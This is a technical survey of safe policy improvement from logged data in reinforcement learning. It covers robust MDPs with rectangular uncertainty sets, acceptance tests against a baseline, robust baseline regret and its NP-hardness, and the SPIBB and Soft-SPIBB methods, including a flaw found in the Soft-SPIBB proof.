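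Exact planning for such coupled sets is hard. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build a confidence region from the observed history and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over it. They show that if the region can have any form, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. The best policy may also have to randomise and remember the past. Memory can help because early outcomes may contain information about later stages. In the example, repeated failures at one stage would suggest that the technician is at the other.

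The robust Bellman equation also holds for s-rectangular sets, in which the worst case can be chosen separately for each state but jointly for the actions within it. Suppose two actions both have an estimated success rate of 0.7, and their true rates fall short of the estimates by at most 0.2 in total. If a policy always takes the same action, the whole shortfall can fall on that action, so the worst-case success rate is 0.5. Taking each action half the time raises this to 0.6, because the policy loses only half of the total shortfall, however it is divided between the actions. An (s, a)-rectangular set would let both actions fall to 0.5 at once, so randomising would not help.

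Grand-Clément relates this difference to two-player games in which the opponent is nature, the usual name for whatever picks the worst model. Nature effectively responds after seeing the action under an (s, a)-rectangular set, whereas under an s-rectangular set it chooses at the same time as the decision-maker, so randomizing the action helps. But he points out that a clinic may find it hard to explain why a random number decided a patient's treatment.

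s-rectangular sets used to be slow to plan with, since each update required a general-purpose optimisation solver. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, break each update into a few simpler problems. For several common families, including L1 sets, their methods run orders of magnitude faster than a commercial solver and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

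### From a robust plan to a safety guarantee

A policy with a high worst case is not necessarily safe in this literature's sense, because a robust planner does not compare it with the baseline. Suppose a service ran one setting for 10,000 episodes with a success rate of 0.70, then switched to another, which has succeeded at a rate of 0.78 over 200 episodes. The Hoeffding lower limits at δ = 0.05 are 0.685 for the old setting and 0.675 for the current one. A robust planner would return to the old setting, which is probably worse, because its larger sample gives it a higher lower limit.

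The standard remedy is an acceptance test. Petrik and colleagues describe it as a comparison between the worst case of the new policy and the best case of the baseline:

min over M of ρ(π, M) ≥ max over M of ρ(π_b, M)

M ranges over the uncertainty set on both sides. The service deploys the new policy if it passes and otherwise keeps the baseline. Both sides are easy to compute for a rectangular set, since the right-hand side only requires the optimistic version of the calculation on the left.

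The set contains the true model M* with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, ρ(π, M*) is at least the left-hand side of the test and ρ(π_b, M*) is at most the right-hand side, so an accepted policy is no worse than the baseline. If the policy fails the test, the baseline stays in place, which is also safe. This gives the guarantee with ζ = 0, and a service willing to accept a loss of up to ζ can subtract ζ from the right-hand side. Because the set's bounds hold for every policy at once, the chance overestimates that mislead the greedy planner don't invalidate the guarantee.

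Petrik and colleagues also prove a tighter bound on the robust method's loss relative to the truly optimal policy than on the greedy planner's. The greedy planner's bound depends on the error at the single worst-measured pair, while the robust method's depends on the errors at the pairs the optimal policy uses, weighted by how often it uses them. A poorly measured pair that the optimal policy never uses therefore doesn't affect the robust method's bound.

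In the three-setting service, the robust choice is C, with a worst case of 0.755. The baseline does best if all three rates are at the tops of their intervals:

0.60 × 0.736 + 0.39 × 0.845 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.782

Since 0.755 is less than 0.782 (0.781 from the rounded rates), the test rejects C. Yet C is clearly a good policy. Its estimated success rate is 0.80 against the baseline's 0.741, and it beats A, the baseline's most common choice, in every model in the set. C would fail even with an allowed loss of ζ = 0.02. To pass with no allowed loss at the same observed rates, C would need about 6,400 episodes instead of 3,000.

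The rejection depends partly on the loose Hoeffding intervals. With the Clopper–Pearson intervals from the previous section, C would just pass, at about 0.770 against 0.768. But the test has a more basic fault, which tighter intervals make less visible but don't fix. It assumes a success rate of 0.755 for C when scoring the new policy and 0.845 when scoring the baseline, although C has only one true rate. Petrik and colleagues note that when the errors are large, even the baseline can fail against itself. It would fail here, because its worst case of 0.699 is below its best case of 0.782.

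### Why the worst case is so low

In a problem with many states, rectangular sets make both sides of the test more extreme. Suppose an episode has to get through ten stages, with two methods available at each. The log contains 300 attempts with each method at every stage. The baseline's method succeeded 90% of the time at each stage and the alternative 95%. The estimated success rate of a whole episode is 0.90¹⁰ = 0.35 for the baseline and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 for the alternative, a large improvement.

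Here, a rectangular set consists of 20 separate intervals. With the usual normal approximation and a total failure probability of 5%, each interval runs from 0.848 to 0.952 for the baseline's method and starts at 0.912 for the alternative. The worst case for the alternative is 0.912¹⁰ = 0.40, and the best case for the baseline is 0.952¹⁰ = 0.61. The alternative therefore fails the test by a wide margin.

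The models behind these numbers are extremely unlikely. For the alternative to succeed only 40% of the time, each of its ten estimates would typically have to be about three standard errors too high. But errors at different stages are independent, so they partly cancel. An analyst who calculated the uncertainty of the whole product directly, again with a total failure probability of 5%, would find that the alternative succeeds at least 55% of the time and the baseline at most 39%. The same data would then easily support the switch. An s-rectangular set wouldn't help, because it limits how errors combine across the actions in one state but still allows the worst case in every state at once.

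Rectangular sets also ignore the fact that a common cause can affect transitions in many states. In an inventory problem, one distribution of demand determines the transitions at every stock level. A rectangular set includes models in which demand is high whenever the shelves are nearly empty and low whenever they are full. Each is bad for the shop, but they can't both hold under a single demand distribution.

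A rectangular set seems to allow a different worst-case distribution each time the process returns to a state, even though the true probabilities stay fixed. Iyengar shows that any extra caution this adds has no serious effect if the policy depends only on the current state, as policies used in practice usually do.

Researchers have tried to reduce the remaining caution with sets that connect the states. In one such family, r-rectangular sets, all transition distributions are mixtures of a few shared factors, so an error in one factor affects many states together. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without restrictions on the rewards, (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman equation always gives the right worst case. If rewards don't depend on the next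 state, the equation also works for r-rectangular sets and some others. But each of these sets then gives every policy the same worst case as some rectangular set, so it is no less cautious than that set. To exploit the cancelling errors in the ten-stage example, a planner has to give up exact dynamic programming and usually has to settle for an approximation.

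## Comparing the new and old policies in the same model

The acceptance test scores the new policy in one model and the baseline in another, although both would run in the same process. Petrik and colleagues propose scoring both in the same model. Their method looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

maximise over π: min over M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

M ranges over the uncertainty set. The bracket is the new policy's gain over the baseline in one model, and the minimum is its smallest gain in any model of the set. The method, robust baseline regret, is named after the negative of this minimum, which is how far the new policy falls short of the baseline in the worst model.

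With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline. The baseline is one of the candidate policies, and its gain over itself is 0 in every model, so the best candidate has a guaranteed gain of at least 0. The set contains the true model M* with probability at least 1 − δ, and when it does, the new policy's gain in M* is at least the guaranteed gain. The method needs no separate test afterwards, because the baseline is already a solution when no other candidate is certain to be better.

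### When uncertainty cancels

Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step example. In the first step, the baseline takes an action worth 0 and the optimal policy takes one worth 1. Both policies then take the same action in the second step, and its discounted reward is either +10 or −10, depending on the model. The acceptance test compares the optimal policy's worst case, 1 − 10 = −9, with the baseline's best case, +10, and rejects the optimal policy. When both policies are evaluated in the same model, the optimal policy is certain to outperform the baseline by 1, since 11 − 10 = 1 and −9 − (−10) = 1. The test would reject the optimal policy for any second-step reward of ±u with u above 0.5.

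In the three-setting service, the acceptance test rejected C by 0.755 to 0.782. With p_A, p_B and p_C as the success rates, the gain from always picking C is

p_C − (0.60 p_A + 0.39 p_C + 0.01 p_B) = 0.61 p_C − 0.60 p_A − 0.01 p_B

The baseline already picks C in 39% of episodes, so that part of C's uncertainty cancels when both policies are compared in the same model. In the worst model for the new policy, C is at the bottom of its interval and A and B are at the top of theirs, which leaves a gain of about 0.0085 over the baseline.

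The method finds a slightly better policy. It moves all of A's probability to C and leaves B at 0.01, so the gain is 0.60 × (p_C − p_A). C's interval starts at 0.7548 and A's ends at 0.7365, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.011. Dropping B as well would add a risk, because B might succeed every time. The method therefore keeps the baseline's behaviour where there is little data, without needing an explicit rule to do so.

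The guaranteed gain is still well below this policy's estimated gain of 0.060. The tighter Clopper–Pearson intervals help here too, raising the guaranteed gain to about 0.027. Even with Hoeffding's intervals, a log of about 2,000 episodes would be enough to guarantee some gain at the same observed rates, whereas C needs about 6,400 to pass the acceptance test.

Comparing two policies in the same model cancels no uncertainty if they never take the same uncertain action. In the ten-stage example of the previous section, the alternative method replaces the baseline's method at every stage. The rectangular set contains a model in which every alternative succeeds 91.2% of the time and every baseline method 95.2%. Switching at any stage lowers the success rate in that model, so the best guaranteed gain is 0 and the service keeps the baseline, even though the same data easily support the switch.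 Scoring both policies in one model makes the two sides of the test consistent, but the rectangular set still makes the test too cautious.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Ordinary robust planning with an (s, a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimal policy, but planning for a guaranteed gain over a baseline may not. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two models and two first actions. Action 2 always earns 2. Action 1 earns 1 in the second model, but in the first model it leads to a choice between 2 and 3. The baseline takes action 1 and, if given the choice, takes 2. A new policy should take 3 there, so only its first action is in doubt.

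| First action of the new policy | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Each half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each action improves on the baseline in one model and only matches it in the other, so the best deterministic policy guarantees an improvement of 0. Randomising between the actions improves on the baseline in both models and guarantees 1/2. No constant factor therefore bounds how much of the guaranteed improvement a service can lose by using only deterministic policies.

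### How far the result can be from optimal

Safety alone would allow a method that never improves anything. Petrik and colleagues therefore also bound the loss of the chosen policy π_S relative to the truly optimal policy π*:

ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π_S, M*) ≤ the smaller of

- 2γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × ( ē(π*) + ē(π_b) )
- ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*)

Here ē(π) is the average L1 radius e(s, a) over state-action pairs, weighted by how often π visits them in the true MDP, with later visits discounted. The second expression is the baseline's loss, so it only restates that π_S is no worse than the baseline.

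The first expression comes from three steps:

1. π_S has the largest guaranteed gain of all policies, so its guaranteed gain is at least that of π*.
2. The guaranteed gain of π* is at least its worst case minus the baseline's best case.
3. Each of these two extremes differs from the true performance by at most the factor in front times the policy's average radius. The 2 appears because the true model and the extreme model can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) limits the value that a misdirected transition can cost, and the other counts the steps at which this can happen.

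The factor in front is the same as in the greedy planner's bound, so with γ = 0.95 the first expression is informative only if the two average radii sum to less than about 0.053. In the 25-cell grid with equal radii, this requires about 72,000 samples for each state-action pair the two policies use, and with less data the theorem guarantees little beyond safety.

Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for the shared model and the acceptance test, so the theorem also does not show that the shared model is better. The bounds are the same because step 2 replaces the shared model with two separate extremes, which loses the advantage of sharing a model. The case for the shared model rests on examples like the one with −9 and +10, where scaling up the rewards can make the acceptance test's extra loss arbitrarily large.

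### Why the worst shared model is hard to find

The worst model for a single policy is easy to compute because its transitions are chosen only to make that policy's return low. When both policies are compared in the same model, the transitions must be chosen to make the new policy's return low and the baseline's return high. These aims can conflict if both policies use the same uncertain transition, and the choice made at one state affects the best choice at others.

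Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed new policy and a rectangular set. According to Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the 2016 proof works only under a restriction on the policies. They prove the hardness of comparing two fixed policies without it. Their proof starts from satisfiability, a standard hard problem about a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. They turn it into a comparison of two policies:

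1. Each occurrence of a variable in the list gets its own uncertain transitions. The worst-case model can set them to true or false independently of the other occurrences, as a rectangular set allows.
2. The first policy goes through the clauses and earns 1 if every clause contains something true.
3. The second policy picks a variable at random and loses 1 if all occurrences of that variable agree.
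4. The first policy can beat the second by 2 only if every clause is true and all occurrences agree, which means that the assignment solves the original problem. If no solution exists, the difference is at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of variables.

Anyone who could quickly find the largest difference between two policies could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. The construction never visits a state twice, so the problem is hard even without loops.

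Loops add another problem. Engelen and colleagues give an example in which an attempt fails with unknown probability x. After a failure, one policy tries again and the other gives up. The two policies perform equally at both extremes, since both succeed at once if x = 0 and neither ever succeeds if x = 1. In between, the policy that tries again does better, by up to 0.072 at x ≈ 0.54 with their rewards and discount factor. A planner that checked only the extreme models would miss this difference. For ordinary robust planning with intervals or L1 sets, checking the extremes is enough.

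The problem becomes easy if the baseline's transitions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same performance in every model, so maximising the guaranteed gain is the same as maximising worst-case performance, which an ordinary robust planner does in polynomial time. Engelen and colleagues show that comparing two given policies is also easy if they share no uncertain state-action pair, because each policy's worst or best case can then be chosen independently. Unfortunately, in both cases, comparing the policies in a shared model leads to the same decision as the acceptance test. The three-setting service is a rare case where the comparison is both useful and easy. It is easy because there is only one step, so the gain is a weighted sum of three rates.

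### Assuming no error in the baseline's actions

Petrik and colleagues base an approximate algorithm on the first easy case. They assume a deterministic baseline, which takes one fixed action in each state. The algorithm sets the error radius to 0 for that action, keeps the ordinary radius e(s, a) for every other action, and solves the resulting robust MDP. It finds the optimal policy in the −9 and +10 example because the baseline takes the uncertain action there.

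They give two reasons for ignoring the error in the transitions for the baseline's actions. The log often comes from the baseline, so it should contain plenty of data on those actions. An error in these transitions also often affects both policies similarly, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

However, the shortcut loses the safety guarantee. Suppose a service ran an old setting for 10,000 episodes with a success rate of 0.70, then switched to a new setting, which has a success rate of 0.66 over 200 episodes. Suppose also that the true rates are 0.70 and 0.72, both well inside their confidence intervals. The algorithm treats 0.66 as exact, compares it with the old setting's lower limit of 0.685, and switches back, which lowers the true success rate by 0.02. The exact method would keep the new setting because it allows for a rate of up to 0.765. Reviewers of the paper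 by Petrik and colleagues noticed the missing guarantee, and one asked whether the approximation could be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution. The paper gives no bound on how much worse it could be.

Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption is very restrictive. If the baseline gives every action some probability, every action counts as a baseline action, so every radius becomes 0. The uncertainty set then shrinks to the estimated model, and the algorithm simply optimises the policy in that model. In the three-setting service it would pick B, just as the greedy planner did. They add that restoring the guarantee requires a conservative test, which failed every time in their experiments, and that the algorithm is too slow to run enough times to measure its safety, except on simple tasks. They left it out of their benchmarks for these reasons.

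The first objection is the serious one, because it means that few logs suit the algorithm. If a deterministic baseline produced the whole log, there is no data on alternative actions, so each of them has the maximum radius of 2. The algorithm can then choose an alternative only if it would improve on the baseline even when it leads straight to the worst state. A baseline that varies its actions produces data on alternatives, but the algorithm then ignores the model's errors for those actions. It works as intended only if the baseline is deterministic and the data on alternatives came from another policy or from occasional deliberate exploration.

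### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Petrik and colleagues describe a still simpler method, the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP). It keeps the estimated transitions and lowers each reward according to the error radius:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − γ R_max / (1 − γ) × e(s, a)

An ordinary planner can solve this model. Since e(s, a) is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), the penalty halves when the count quadruples. Petrik and colleagues prove that a policy's performance in the adjusted model is never higher than its worst-case performance over the uncertainty set. If the set contains M*, the adjusted model therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's true performance. A service is then safe if it accepts the new policy only when this lower bound exceeds the baseline's best-case performance.

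This approach is even more cautious than robust planning. The penalty is calculated as if every error lowered the value by as much as the reward limits allow, whatever the nearby states are really worth. In the 25-cell grid with a hidden trap, where every other cell earns 1 per step, 1,000 samples of each pair gave a worst-case value of 6.4. With the same number of samples, the penalty is 4.2 per step, which exceeds the reward and gives an adjusted value of about −65, although no policy in that grid can earn less than 0. The penalty falls below the reward only after about 18,000 samples per pair.

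Laroche and colleagues found the same problem in their own grid, where reaching the goal earns 1. They calculated a theoretical penalty of about 100/√N for an action with N samples, so even an action with 10,000 samples would be penalized by 1, as much as the goal earns. They replaced the 100 with an adjustable constant and got good results at 0.003, over 30,000 times smaller. At 0.004 or more, the policies avoided the poorly sampled area around the goal, and at 0.002 or less, the penalty had almost no effect. With such a small constant, the adjusted performance is no longer a proven lower bound, so the tuned method is a heuristic. It is also awkward to use on a single log, because finding the right constant took many simulated datasets where the policies' true performance was known.

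### The experiments of 2016

Petrik and colleagues compared four methods: plain planning in the estimated model, the reward-adjusted MDP, robust planning with the acceptance test, and their approximate algorithm. The first problem was a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows that represents customers of a website. The column is the stage of the customer's visit, and the row is a trait such as overall satisfaction. Rewards depend only on the column and range from −3 to 5. The row determines whether an attempt to change column fails 90%, 20% or 30% of the time. The baseline is the best policy for someone who ignores the row.

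The results are averages over 40 runs, with up to 3,000 sampled transitions. The approximate algorithm stayed above the baseline and was clearly the best method when data were scarce. With few samples, plain planning could perform much worse than the baseline, and the reward-adjusted method was extremely conservative.

This is encouraging but doesn't establish safety, because an average can hide bad runs and a method that fails 5% of the time would fail only about twice in 40 runs. The data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, so the baseline's actions had no more samples than the others. The first reason for ignoring errors on the baseline's actions therefore did not apply. One reviewer also asked for a comparison with robust planning without the acceptance test, since the approximate algorithm has no guarantee either. Petrik and colleagues published no such comparison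 for the grid, so it is unclear how much of the advantage on the grid comes from the modified uncertainty set and how much from skipping the test.

The second problem was trading energy with a battery. The planner observes the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price, then decides how much to buy or sell. Battery physics is well understood, so only the transitions between ten price levels are uncertain. That is far less to learn than separate transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline comes from a simplified version with three price levels. Over 5 runs, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases, and robust planning without the baseline did about as well as plain planning.

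However, all the differences from the baseline were within about 0.2%, and 5 runs are too few to conclude much about differences that small. The zero-error assumption also fits this problem badly, as another reviewer suspected. Prices move the same way whatever the battery does, so the estimated price transitions can't be exact for the baseline's action and wrong for the other actions in the same state.

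### Later algorithms

Later work has mostly changed the problem instead of solving it exactly. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *ARMOR* (2022) keep the comparison with a baseline and use it to train neural networks.

Other algorithms measure regret against the optimal policy of each model. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that, in a fixed model, this regret obeys a Bellman equation. The regret at a state is the expected loss from taking the current action instead of the best one, plus the expected regret at the next state. This makes step-by-step planning possible, but the resulting policy may not be safe. In the three-setting service, B might succeed every time, so a policy that never picks B could have a regret of 0.245. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret picks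 B about 52% of the time and C otherwise. If B's success rate is at the bottom of its interval, that policy can fall 0.059 below the baseline.

Engelen and colleagues also measure regret against the optimal policy, but they prepare several policies in advance and choose among them after deployment. They divide the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells, compute the best policy for the middle of each cell, and group policies that do well in the same cells. In a data-centre cooling problem with returns of up to 2,080, the largest regret over 1,000 sampled models was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The true maximum may be higher because the sample can miss the worst model. These figures also assume that the service uses the best of the prepared policies. To identify it, the service has to run them in the real process, including any that are worse than the baseline.

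## Keeping the old policy where data is thin

In the three-setting service, the policy with the largest guaranteed gain moved A's probability to C and left B, which had 30 episodes, at the baseline's 1%. Finding such a policy exactly is NP-hard in general. Laroche and colleagues avoid the search by requiring the new policy to stay at the baseline in similar cases. Where the log has too few samples of an action, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. They call the method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). This bootstrapping is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data.

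### The rule

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧. It works as follows:

1. Count the samples of every state-action pair.
2. Freeze each pair with fewer than N∧ samples, so that its probability stays at the baseline's.
3. Starting from the baseline, compute the value of every action in the estimated model, assuming that the current policy makes all later choices.
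4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the actions that are not frozen, and give the total to whichever of them has the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The repetition is necessary because changing the policy in one state changes the value of every action that leads there. Laroche and colleagues prove that the loop ends with the best-performing policy in the estimated model among those that keep the frozen probabilities. The loop takes barely more computation than ordinary planning and is not followed by an acceptance test.

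With N∧ = 100, the service keeps B's probability at 0.01. The remaining 0.99 all goes to C, which has a higher estimated success rate than A. The exact method found the same policy.

Any threshold from 31 to 1,170 gives this result. At 30 or below, B is also free, so SPIBB always picks B, as the greedy planner does. Above 1,170, C is frozen too. That leaves at most A free, so A keeps its baseline probability and the new policy is the same as the baseline.

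SPIBB uses the estimates for free actions without adjusting for their uncertainty, so only the threshold protects against chance errors. In the earlier service example, the old setting succeeded in 70% of 10,000 episodes and the current setting in 66% of 200, while their true rates are 0.70 and 0.72. With N∧ = 100, both settings are free, and SPIBB switches back to the old setting, which is worse. With N∧ = 500, the current setting is frozen at a probability of 1, so the policy doesn't change.

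SPIBB also needs a baseline that sometimes takes different actions in the same state. If a deterministic baseline produced the whole log, every other action has no samples and its probability stays at 0, so SPIBB can only return the baseline. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with a deterministic baseline they designed for a benchmark, so they made it act at random 10% of the time.

### What the theorem guarantees

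Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy π_new is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

M̂ is the estimated model, and V_max is a limit on the size of any expected return. (The main text of their paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, apparently by mistake. The proof in the appendix ends with it inside, as does the restatement by Wienhöft and colleagues.)

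The square root is essentially the L1 radius of a state-action pair with N∧ samples. The whole first term bounds how much estimation errors can distort the comparison between the two policies, and the bracket is the estimated gain. If the estimated gain is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Quadrupling N∧ halves the error term, but it also keeps the old policy at more pairs, which tends to reduce the estimated gain.

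In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the worst-measured state-action pair had an L1 error of 2, the maximum possible, which made the greedy planner's bound useless. SPIBB's bound replaces the smallest count in the log with a threshold that the user chooses. At the thresholds used in practice, the bound is still too loose to guarantee much, for reasons given in the section on data requirements.

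It may seem odd that the guarantee holds at all. The estimated model can be badly wrong about frozen pairs, and the new policy still takes those actions. The proof deals with this by treating an episode as a series of free choices:

1. After each free choice, the process runs on until the policy next picks a free action. It takes only frozen actions in between.
2. During these stretches, every policy that respects the frozen probabilities behaves exactly like the baseline. Such policies differ only in their free choices.
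3. The baseline produced the log, so each recorded instance of a free pair continues with a sample of the stretch that follows it. The log therefore has at least N∧ samples of where the stretch leads and what it earns, even if it passes through pairs that occur only once.
4. The L1 bound then applies to whole stretches instead of single steps. With ε standing for the square root in the formula, the estimated performance of any policy that respects the frozen probabilities is off by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ).
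5. The baseline is one of these policies. The estimated gain compares two performances, so it is off by at most twice that amount, which is the first term of ζ.

In the service, both policies pick B 1% of the time, so even a large error about B cancels in the comparison between them.

The third step works only if the baseline produced the log. If another policy did, the recorded stretches show what happens under that policy, and the proof no longer applies.

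### Dropping actions that look bad

Freezing also preserves the baseline's rare mistakes. If B had succeeded in 3 episodes out of 30 instead of 27, SPIBB would still have to pick it 1% of the time. Laroche and colleagues therefore propose a variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, in which the new policy may reduce the probability of a thinly sampled action but not increase it. Their own example has one state with four actions:

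| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough samples? | SPIBB | Π≤b variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but neither method is allowed to take it more often than the baseline does. The only difference in the variant is that it drops action 1 and moves that action's probability to action 3.

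The variant has no safety guarantee, because the second step of the proof requires the policy to behave like the baseline between free choices, and the variant does not. It may also drop a good action after a few unlucky samples. In most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, however, it was safer than SPIBB and performed better. They attribute this to the baseline's tendency to take better-than-average actions. The thinly sampled actions are then mostly ones that the baseline avoids for good reason, so dropping them usually helps. When they collected the data with a policy that picks all moves equally often, rarely sampled actions were no longer likely to be worse, and SPIBB did slightly better than the variant.

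### Results on the grid

The main test used the 5×5 grid described earlier, with 100,000 random logs for each size from 10 episodes to 10,000. Laroche and colleagues ran robust planning and the reward-adjusted method (RaMDP) without an acceptance test, because the test always failed. With the test, robust planning returned the baseline for every log of fewer than 50,000 episodes. They present the scores as graphs, which rank the methods as follows:

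| Method | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain planning | Above the baseline but far from optimal | Poor, sometimes even with very large logs |
| Robust planning | Below plain planning | Too low to appear on the graph |
| RaMDP, tuned | Joint best | Below the baseline for small logs |
| SPIBB | Close behind the best | A little below the variant's |
| Π≤b variant | Joint best | Above the baseline throughout |

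Robust planning performed worst even though it is the method designed around the worst case. Most of the logged transitions are in the middle of the grid, so the uncertainty set is narrow there, and staying there is nearly certain to earn 0. Samples are scarce near the goal, so the worst model in the set makes moves there turn out badly. Laroche and colleagues define the set to allow errors in rewards too, so a thinly sampled move could even have a negative reward. The policy with the best worst case therefore stays in the middle instead of heading for the goal. Changing the confidence level made little difference.

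Comparing against the baseline avoids this problem, because the baseline also has to cross the poorly sampled area to reach the goal. SPIBB copies the baseline's moves in that area and improves on the baseline elsewhere.

SPIBB was also less sensitive to tuning than RaMDP. Raising N∧ just makes SPIBB more cautious. At N∧ = 20, it was safe and still came close to the optimum with large logs. But with a low N∧ and only 10 episodes, its 1%-CVaR fell slightly below the baseline.

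Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on logs from the policy that picks every move equally often, which breaks the proof's assumption. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the log had at most 20 episodes.

### Good and bad baselines

A single grid could happen to suit one method, so Laroche and colleagues also generated random MDPs with 50 states and four actions, where each action in a given state can lead to four next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which they placed in the state hardest to reach. They set the baseline's quality with a number η, which would be 0 for a baseline that does as well as acting at random and 1 for an optimal one.

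With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), plain planning and RaMDP did best on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too cautious with small logs and caught up only with larger ones. A poor baseline is easy to beat, and copying it wherever data is thin means copying many bad choices. This baseline is also close to random, so its data covers the actions fairly evenly, which helps plain planning.

With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the Π≤b variant of SPIBB had the best mean, followed by RaMDP, SPIBB and, close behind, plain planning. Only SPIBB and its variant were safe as measured by the 1%-CVaR. When η was varied, RaMDP was unsafe with strong baselines or small logs, while the Π≤b variant with N∧ = 10 was always safe. At η = 0.9, the Π≤b variant became slightly unsafe when N∧ was too low.

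These failures are smaller than they look on the normalised scale, where the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. At η = 0.9, a policy that scores −0.5 is still 85% of the way from random to optimal performance.

The way these baselines were made probably also favours SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues start from the true optimal values, turn them into a policy that prefers better actions, and add random mistakes until performance drops to the chosen level. Such a baseline retains much of the optimal policy, so copying it works unusually well. A policy designed by hand may be wrong in more systematic ways.

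In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) added a second goal to the benchmark after generating the baseline, which reduces this advantage. The new goal is easier to reach, and the baseline was not designed to reach it. Plain planning and RaMDP then had the best mean performance, even at η = 0.9, but they were unsafe, while the SPIBB methods were safe.

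### A budget instead of a threshold

SPIBB treats an action with 99 samples and one with none in the same way if N∧ = 100, and an action with 101 samples as fully reliable. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with a budget for changes. Each action has an error bound e(s, a), which shrinks as its count grows, and in every state the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

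where the sum runs over the actions. Moving probability between well-sampled actions uses little of the budget ε, and moving it to a thinly sampled action uses a lot. They call the method Soft-SPIBB. SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for frozen pairs and ε/2 for all others.

The half-widths of the service's Hoeffding intervals can serve as error bounds, which gives 0.036 for A, 0.282 for B and 0.045 for C. Moving all of A's probability to C uses 0.049 of the budget ε. With ε = 0.05, this leaves almost nothing, so B's share rises only from 0.010 to 0.014. With ε = 0.10, the best policy assigns probability 0.225 to B and 0.775 to C.

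In a one-step problem like this, if all the intervals are correct, the estimated gain differs from the true gain by at most the budget ε. With ε = 0.05, the estimated gain is 0.060, so the true gain is at least 0.010. With ε = 0.10, the estimated gain rises to 0.081, but the new policy could be up to 0.019 worse than the baseline.

Nadjahi and colleagues find the best policy within the budget by repeating the same loop as SPIBB and solving a small linear program in each state. A faster approximate version moves probability from the lowest-valued action to the action that offers the largest increase in value per unit of error, until the budget runs out. This version took about twice as long as plain planning but less time than SPIBB, and it performed nearly the same as the exact version. On the random MDPs, it beat SPIBB on average and in the worst runs. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, it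 fell slightly below the baseline only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 episodes.

### The flaw in the proof

With many states, the budget in each state is not enough for a guarantee, because the new policy may reach states where the model is much less accurate. Nadjahi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, when the baseline chooses the next action, the expected error bound at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the bound at the current pair, with κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the expected bound can grow by only about 5% per step. Under this assumption, they prove a limit on the loss for every policy within the budget.

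Scholl and colleagues show that the assumption fails for very simple processes. Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. With n = 4 and 1,000 logged episodes, the starting state has 1,000 samples, but each final state has only about 250. Error bounds are proportional to 1/√N, so the bound doubles in a single step. In general it grows by a factor of at least √n, however the samples are divided. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above 0.707, and a larger n breaks it for smaller γ.

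The problem arises outside contrived cases too, because data becomes sparse wherever a process branches into states that it rarely reaches in other ways. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on Nadjahi and colleagues' random MDPs. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

The theorem can't support a claim that Soft-SPIBB is safe, but this doesn't show that it is unsafe, and its good benchmark results still stand. Others have repeated the safety claim. Microsoft Research, for example, says on a project page that Soft-SPIBB keeps its guarantees even when the baseline is learnt from the data.

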